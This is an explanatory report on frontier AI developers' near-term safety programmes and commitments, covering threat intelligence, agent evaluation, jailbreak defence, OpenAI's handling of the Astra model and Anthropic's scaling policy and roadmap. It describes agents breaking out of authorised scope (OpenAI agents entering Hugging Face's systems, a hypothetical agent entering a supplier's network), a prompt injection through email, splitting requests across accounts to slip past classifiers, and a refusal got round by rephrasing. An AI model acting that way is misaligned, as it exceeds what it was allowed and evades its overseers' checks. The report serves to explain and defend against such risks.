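# Near-term safety programmes of frontier AI developers: threat intelligence, agent evaluation and jailbreak defence

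## What frontier developers do about near-term risk

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some of their safety work addresses harms that could occur within months, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malware, or an automated assistant deleting files that nobody told it to touch. This work commonly takes three forms. Threat intelligence means investigating who is misusing a service, how and why, so that the developer can stop them. Agent evaluation means testing what AI systems can do, and what they will do, when they act with little supervision. Jailbreak defence means trying to stop users from getting past a model's restrictions.

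### Models, agents and safeguards

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a written question, and produces an output, such as an answer. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which adds the chat window, the filters and whatever else a customer needs. A developer can therefore make a product safer by training the model differently or by changing only what surrounds it.

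An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. If a program crashes, a chatbot can explain why, while an agent can open the files, run the program, edit a line and run it again, repeating this until the crash is fixed or it gives up. The model only produces text. Software around it, called a scaffold, turns some of that text into commands, feeds the results back to the model and keeps a record of what has happened. The same model can do much more damage with a web browser and a payment card than in a chat window.

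A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use of a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups its members' safeguards roughly by where they act. Developers can filter the training data so that a model never learns certain things, though much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The biology that helps with a vaccine, for example, may also help someone modify a pathogen. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor its inputs and outputs so they can intervene. They can restrict who has access to the model and what an agent can reach, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to files and networks. They can also help outsiders defend themselves, for instance by passing warnings to governments. Developers typically use several of these safeguards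 at once, so that one may catch what another misses.

Developers monitor the use of their models mostly with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flag or block harmful use. Many classifiers score how likely a text is to be harmful, and the developer sets the score at which an answer is blocked or a human reviewer is notified. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, as might happen to a nurse asking about overdoses. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into steps that look innocent.

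### Misuse and unauthorised conduct

Google DeepMind's paper on its safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.

Unauthorised conduct occurs when an agent takes a harmful or forbidden step that nobody asked for. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a real case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Such tests involve some hacking, but only of targets the testers have chosen.

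Shah and colleagues instead distinguish misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from mistakes, where it causes harm without realising. For example, an agent running a power grid might mistakenly overload a line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. It is hard to establish whether a system acted knowingly, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use a very expansive notion of what it means for a system to know something. If a customer's backups are deleted, investigators can use the logs to establish whether an agent deleted them and whether anyone told it to, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent knew better. "Unauthorised conduct" covers both possibilities, which is a drawback because a blunder and a deliberate evasion probably need different repairs. But when testing whether something has gone wrong, it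 is easier to check whether the agent had permission than what it knew.

Some cases are mixed. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, to turn the agent against its user. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might read a line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user never authorised that, but a person did direct the harm, so this is misuse by an outsider through somebody else's agent. Shah and colleagues accept that their own categories overlap. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In that case, they would have the developer apply protections against both misuse and misalignment.

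Threat intelligence deals with misuse. Its investigators look for threat actors, the people or groups that try to use a system to do harm. Jailbreak defence also deals with misuse, since users carry out jailbreaks. Agent evaluation has to cover both misuse and harmful actions that an agent takes without being told to. If an agent can break into a practice network, the developer learns what a criminal could use it for, and if it strays from that network into another, the developer also learns something about what it may do without instructions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that automated detection can help with either problem, so a classifier that engineers built to catch criminals may also help catch misbehaving agents.

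### What makes a risk near-term

Safety work is near-term if it addresses a harm that is possible with current models, or with models developers expect within months, and if the developer can put the countermeasure in place now.

A risk can be near-term regardless of how large the harm would be or whether it has already happened. An attack with a biological weapon would be a near-term risk if a model due out this winter could help with it. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to research and prepare protections against severe harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would make those harms possible.

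A classifier that blocks questions about growing a dangerous pathogen passes both parts of the test. Unlearning, which means removing a dangerous ability from a model after training, has not yet passed both. It addresses a current harm, but Shah and colleagues call the technique elusive and worry that it may damage useful abilities too much, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a little retraining may restore the removed knowledge.

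Other proposals do not count as near-term work because the systems they concern do not exist yet. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on how intelligent superintelligent systems may become relative to people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He argued that systems vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. For the immediate term, by contrast, he expects alignment and "monitorability" (how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions) to be what holds progress back.

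Research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people starts from the difficulty of supervising them, which Shah and colleagues say grows with the gap in ability between system and overseer. Researchers are therefore interested in scalable oversight, where AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. In one version, called debate, two models argue opposite positions so that each exposes the flaws in the other's case. The approach depends on judging an answer being easier than producing one, which is typically true but may not always be. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as a promising research direction, not as current practice.

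The line between the two kinds of work is unclear, though, and it shifts. Shah and colleagues plan for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in model scale, which may well take longer than months, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Even so, they mostly favour measures that engineers can easily apply to current training methods. They find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, so they want protections that can be added at short notice.

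Containing an AI system was for years a subject for thought experiments, but it is now an engineering problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for training frontier models with no live internet access. It also describes how the company red-teams its own containment, which means attacking it to find weaknesses. In these tests, teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet or cross a security boundary.

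### How the strands feed one another

Developers evaluate agents to learn what a model could do, build jailbreak defences to limit who can use that ability, and gather threat intelligence to find misuse that still gets past those defences. They can use what they find in the next round of tests and defences.

The rules for the loop are set out in a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one example. Some newer frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also serve to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. A framework usually includes capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections.

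In a hypothetical case, a developer has nearly finished a new model. Its testers put the model in a scaffold, point it at a practice network of dummy servers and tell it to break in. It succeeds, which crosses the cyberattack threshold in the company's framework, so the company cannot release the model without stronger safeguards. If the model had failed, the developer might have argued that it needed no extra safeguards because it could not do the harm. That argument would depend heavily on whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

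Engineers now train the model to refuse requests for intrusions, place a classifier in front of it and set up a separate channel for security professionals whose identity the company has checked. A red team then tries to break these safeguards. Shah and colleagues recommend giving such a team unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team can. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) identifies that model as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" cyber capability.

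A week later, a user asks the model to find a way into a company's mail server and copy the director's mailbox. The classifier blocks the request. The user tries again, claiming to be a penetration tester, someone organisations authorise to attack their systems so that they can fix the weaknesses. This could be true, but a thief could send the same words, and the model cannot verify his claim with the company. The developer's service therefore directs him to the channel for verified professionals.

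The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers that work by prompting a language model to judge each text can miss a harmful task when a user splits it into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. For example, someone trying to steal email could open three accounts, then use one to ask how a particular make of mail server handles log-ins, another to get help with a failing script, and the third to ask how to compress a very large mailbox. Each question would look like routine IT work, and all three would get through.

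Investigators then take over the case from the software. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short public description of its team, staff find concerning activity through detection tools, enforcement colleagues, outside partners and open sources. They work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor was. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and share relevant findings. In the invented case, an investigator notices that the three accounts share a payment card and that their conversations mention the same server. Read together, the conversations describe a break-in, so she bans the accounts and warns the company.

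She then shares her findings with the other teams. Engineers add a detector that looks across accounts. The red team starts splitting its own attacks into pieces. The evaluators had only tested whether the model could carry out a whole intrusion, and for the next model they also test how much the pieces help a beginner.

By its own account, Anthropic uses what it learns from misuse to strengthen its safeguards. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company did this in each of its published cases. In a separate analysis of accounts it had banned, Anthropic says it updated its classifiers and widened what its detectors look for to include behaviour typical of high-risk actors. One of its risk reports lists threat intelligence alongside real-time classifiers, access controls and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

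The loop has to run differently for unauthorised conduct by the agent itself. For example, a genuine penetration tester who has passed the identity check and holds a contract to attack one server might use an agent that finds the server well defended and breaks in through a supplier's network instead. Testing the agent's conduct before release, blocking its access to every address outside the contract, or monitoring its actions might have helped. Jailbreak defences and account bans would not, because the case involves no jailbreak or threat actor.

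Developers learn from incidents, some of which happen before a model has any customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists this incident among the developments that added urgency to OpenAI's work on monitoring, alignment and containment. By November OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and it was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

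The loop works only if the developer can see how people use its model. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, where the company can't read conversations or close accounts. Even on the developer's own service, investigators can only learn from the misuse they notice. If the intruder had used three different payment cards and been a little vaguer about the server, the next round of tests might have included nothing about him.

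## How developers state their safety commitments

Developers set out what they will do about these risks in safety frameworks and related documents. Their commitments take four forms: conditional rules, dated goals, statements of expectation and legal duties. One document may contain several of these. A developer faces much milder consequences for breaking some kinds of commitment than others.

### Four forms of promise

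A conditional rule requires a developer to take set protective steps if a model's dangerous abilities reach a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, if a model's hacking ability reaches the level the company calls Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with deadlines. One goal is to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement.

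A statement of expectation is a developer's forecast about itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, says the company expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

SB 53, a California state law, requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research centre GovAI.

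The four kinds of commitment differ in what happens when a developer fails to meet them. If it trains a model past a threshold without the required protection, outsiders can accuse it of breaking its conditional rule, provided they agree that the model crossed the threshold. If it misses a deadline, it can set a new one and explain why. A bad forecast of its own performance is only an error. If it fails to file a report with the state, an authority outside the company can impose a penalty, which isn't possible for the other three failures.

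Developers tend to keep their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to cover these duties and kept its Preparedness Framework for its broader approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them.

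Since 2023, developers have begun to tie their safety commitments to what their models can do. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that their models would be tested internally and externally before release, regardless of the models' capabilities. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, which required stricter protections for more capable models, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By early 2026, eleven companies had followed Anthropic in adopting a framework, by Williams and Freund's count.

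### What happened when Astra crossed a threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans a release. The first real case under the rule for Critical models arose in August 2026.

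A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can take a high-level goal, such as disabling a particular company's network, and devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the unreleased model that became GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

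OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. OpenAI had tested the model on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During the test, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had disclosed and used them in an attack. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user's account full control.

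Read literally, the rule called for a halt to development, but OpenAI halted only part of it. On 18 August OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluation already met its strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the designation. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks.)

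OpenAI can reasonably reply that the halt applies only until it has specified a Critical standard, and that it had written stricter requirements in August. Two of these, which it described in September, require its safeguards to robustly prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. Both are sensible, but an outsider would struggle to check whether the safeguards meet them. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company therefore wrote the standard, applied it and found that it had passed within four weeks of its first warning.

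In 2025, AI Lab Watch argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

Still, the rule had drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also warned that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI might have taken some of these steps anyway, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. But the threshold gave outsiders a public definition to judge the model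 against, and gave the company an obvious moment to explain itself.

In the same framework, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. But on 18 August 2026, with Astra already in testing, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since introduced further conditional rules, which it described in a post of 18 November: a model has to pass one safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also reported that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

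OpenAI's rule also lets it lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it rigorously confirms the release, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the other company.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' conditional rules differ mostly in what triggers them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. It has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

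Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that would cause them. Under this framework, if Meta cannot reduce the risk, it stops developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to bring about such an outcome. It withholds a model that would help significantly but fall short of enabling the outcome. Because of the word "uniquely", the commitment to stop development might not cover a model that offers no more help than a rival's existing model. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own criteria for choosing which abilities to track.

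xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relies more on numbers. To release a model, xAI wanted it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Numbers like these are easier to check than a judgement that risk is acceptably low. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and a fixed list of restricted requests tells xAI little about what a persistent attacker could get.

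All three companies revise these documents, so the details date quickly.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic dropped the conditional rule in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build those measures in time.

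Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on leading models. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also worried about its own incentives. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one.

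The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. From the second version onward, a footnote in the policy let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund call this an escape clause and conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. Many readers nonetheless thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

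In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. On its own, it will at least maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, access controls and security against the theft of model weights. Stronger security meant to stop a state from stealing the weights now appears only among the recommendations. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic weakened its promise to add stronger protections later but did not lower any already in place.

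Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger and explains its reasons for going ahead. These reports also cover models that Anthropic uses internally, if it judges that they pose significant extra risks. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

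Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither situation seems likely to arise often. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the leading American developers as often only a few months apart. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other signatories agreed to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, with no exception for competitive pressure.

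Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and this wording remains in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

In the same months, Anthropic twice revised its threshold for automated AI research, the ability that makes a model highly capable. In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that other factors might be slowing research down as fast as AI sped it up, in which case the trend might continue. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define precisely. Its argument may be sound, but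 a conditional rule constrains a company less if the company can redefine the condition as its models approach it.

Anthropic may since have activated part of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that the company announced this in November. This single source is thin evidence.

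### The Frontier Safety Roadmap and its record

With version 3.0, Anthropic required itself to maintain the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company calls the Roadmap's targets "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress on them openly. The table covers every goal since February 2026, combining the Roadmap of 19 October with *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of finished or changed goals. For at least some goals, the archive also records how confident Anthropic was of success.

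| Goal | Target date | Confidence in the archive | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention: write an internal report, then decide on a new goal | 1 April 2026 | High | Report completed 29 March; follow-up goal dropped 5 May |
| "Moonshot" security: choose and begin one to three projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed by 2 April |
| Moonshot: first phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026, then 30 September | None | Postponed 5 May; later "broadly achieved" |
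| Moonshot: prototype that traces outputs to a specific set of model weights | 30 September 2026 | None | Completed |
| A roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Completed, by a log entry of 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired 19 October |
| World-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October 2026 |
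| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Not yet archived | Open; set 19 October |
| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Not yet archived | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" in internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Not yet archived | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Not yet archived | Open; set 19 October |
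| "Leveling up across the board" in security | 1 July 2027 | Not yet archived | Open; widened 19 October |

Seven of these goals are no longer on the Roadmap. Anthropic counts six of them as completed and one as retired, but a stricter assessor would count fewer as completed.

The data-retention goal concerned customers whose conversations Anthropic agrees not to keep. The arrangement protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. In February Anthropic planned to analyse the problem and set new goals based on the result. The detailed wording also allowed it to announce that it would set no new goal, and it did so in May. It explained that it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models and did not think another public deadline would help. Anthropic's archive labels the goal "Completed", which is correct for the report but generous for the plan to set new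 goals.

The postponed moonshot goal was a small-scale trial of extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic delayed the first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on the broader "leveling up" goal, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and listed the controls it would need, but it had not focused on the corresponding physical security, which the original description included. It also planned to run models in isolated environments soon, so it may have changed its mind about feasibility.

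The Constitution goal is the clearest case of a goal that Anthropic did not fully meet. Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The company gave itself until 1 October to check a sample of its training data against the document, assess the models' behaviour and thoroughly test its arguments that the models were safe. It kept the Constitution up to date and assessed the models' behaviour, but it tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching. It retired the goal eighteen days after the deadline.

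That explanation is candid, and dropping a redundant check may well be sensible. The work no longer has a deadline, but Anthropic's October Roadmap still includes "upholding Claude's Constitution" among the things the company expects to have accomplished by the time AI could automate research, possibly in early 2027.

Anthropic did better on other goals. It finished its red-teaming goal almost three months early, with an automated system that found jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty. The prototype for tracing outputs led Anthropic to sign all its internal model traffic cryptographically, which has already revealed one harmless glitch. Anthropic counted a separate publication, its Advanced AI Framework, as meeting its goal for a policymakers' roadmap.

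Anthropic's three oldest open goals are broad. The "eyes on everything" goal is to keep central records of all the company's critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The "leveling up" goal is to achieve a strong majority of the security improvements on a list, and Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to that list in October. None of the three deadlines has changed since the Anthropic Roadmap of 5 May. As of 24 November, the company had logged no change since 19 October.

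### Whether a revisable goal still binds

Anthropic justifies the Roadmap by arguing that a public goal acts as a "forcing function". Security and safety projects often need several departments to cooperate, and the work may conflict with commercial priorities. For example, an engineer may need another team to delay a product so that it can record what its AI agents do. She will probably find it easier to get that delay if the company has published a date for the whole project. All full-time employees receive the unredacted Roadmap, so they can also see when the work is behind schedule. Anthropic believes its earlier policy had this effect when the company was preparing the ASL-3 protections.

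Critics reply that a company can't be bound by a promise it is free to rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the Roadmap sets "public goals", not commitments, and that what the policy does call commitments hardly qualify. Mowshowitz sees nothing in the plan as a whole "likely to importantly bind" a company that already cares about safety as it understands the risks. Williams and Freund are more favourable to the Roadmap, but note that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could easily have made firmer promises, such as a minimum budget or staffing level for the Roadmap's goals.

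The red-teaming goal is the best evidence for Anthropic's view. The company was only moderately confident of success, so it could plausibly have failed. It defined success in advance as a report comparing its own findings with those from the bug bounty. Anthropic met the goal early, though it graded the result itself, and outsiders cannot know whether it would have done the same work without a public date. The goal did at least give readers something specific to ask about.

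Anthropic said it set no new data-retention goal because other internal processes would push the work along. If so, a public deadline is less necessary than the forcing-function argument suggests, but outsiders cannot see whether those processes are working. Anthropic could also retire the Constitution goal after its deadline without calling it missed, and no goal in the archive is labelled as missed.

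The postponed moonshot is more ambiguous, because a company that never moved a date might waste effort on a plan that no longer made sense. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out, and here it had a better reason: it moved people to work it considered more urgent. But almost any delay can be described as a change of priorities. Readers could compare the old and new wording because Anthropic keeps both online. The Roadmap therefore binds the company weakly, in that Anthropic can change a goal with few consequences but can't easily hide the change.

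This kind of pressure can't replace the old pledge. Anthropic could meet all twelve goals on time and still train or release a model whose risks it considered unacceptable, which a pledge to pause is meant to prevent. Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer the new arrangement on balance, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and think it is better to be honest about that than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They seem right about honesty, but admitting that the old pledge was weak does not provide stronger protection.

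Developers sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. On 30 November Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on AI legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. These steps suggest that Anthropic was still willing to slow down after it dropped the pledge. But outsiders had no rule that gave them reason to expect the delay, and they could not have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if it had not delayed.

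Both companies now want shared rules, which would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits on ability Sam Altman proposed the same day would require each company to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass one. This would extend the conditional rule to the whole industry. OpenAI left open who would enforce it. The company suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A shared threshold would need a better measure, or at least one that outsiders could verify.

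Amodei's proposals for legislation include embedded evaluators (outsiders with access similar to an employee's) and controls on the pace of development. Anthropic's two open policy goals cover the same subjects, so the company may count the essay towards them, much as it counted the Advanced AI Framework. The automated-investigations goal, due on 1 January 2027, will be harder to grade. Anthropic plans to begin with possible cyberattacks on some of its products, and the Roadmap's summary gives no measure of an "effective" investigation.

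## How threat intelligence teams find and stop misuse

Threat intelligence overlaps with content moderation, but a moderator, or a classifier doing the same job, decides whether a single message breaks a rule. A threat intelligence investigator looks at what an account has done over weeks and which other accounts seem to belong to the same people.

The difference between moderation and threat intelligence matters most when every message looks harmless. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users once they had used up a quota of messages. Its instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single chat showed the deception or the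 charges. A moderator would probably have passed nearly all of the messages. The studio's technical documents were much more revealing, since they described features for hiding from app-store reviewers.

### The steps of an investigation

An investigation can start when a classifier flags a conversation or when someone outside the company sends a tip. A group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about people it had already removed from its own service led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. A classifier needs the text of the conversation, and investigators can use a tip only if they have records they can search for the name, website or published article it mentions.

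Investigators then look for related accounts. They can compare payment details, email addresses, network addresses, working hours and the files that users upload. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. In another case, about 70 supposedly independent news sites shared one hosting deployment, which let investigators trace them to a single account. Other links are much weaker. For example, Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN server in two cases of Chinese police surveillance, but a VPN, which hides a user's location, may route thousands of unrelated customers' traffic through one server.

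Stolen access makes this step harder. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer's account. The activity seemed to come from the keys' owners, and banning an account in such a case punishes a victim of the theft.

Investigators next judge intent, and for this they need the conversations themselves. A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier lookups, price requests and tender documents, and Anthropic calls each of these tasks mundane on its own. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Without those briefings, the case for a ban would have been much weaker.

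Attribution, or working out who is behind the activity, has several levels, and investigators may succeed at one and fail at the next. Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which clients had paid for the articles. The company therefore states how confident it is in many of its conclusions. It has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, but only low confidence that a person who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Readers can judge from these labels roughly how strong the evidence is, but not what would change the investigators' minds.

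Operators' carelessness often gives investigators good evidence of who is behind an operation. Three Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their employers in conversation with Claude. Technical skill used to be another clue, because only well-funded groups could run complicated attacks. Anthropic says skill is no longer a reliable clue, since a lone criminal with an AI model can now do similar work.

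Once investigators are confident enough, the company bans the accounts and watches for the same people coming back, which they often do. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A ban also can't remove software that a user has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system for monitoring the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic concedes that its ban disrupted the design work but not the deployment, because the system runs on local computers with local models.

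The company may also warn victims, other companies and the authorities. After a series of thefts by suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, Anthropic contacted victims and governments. To warn victims, investigators have to find their names in the attackers' conversations or files. They can also publish indicators of compromise, traces such as web addresses or file names that let others check whether the same attacker has reached them.

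Finally, the teams use their findings to improve the safeguards. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic says it is using this failure in its model training.

### What investigators lose under zero retention

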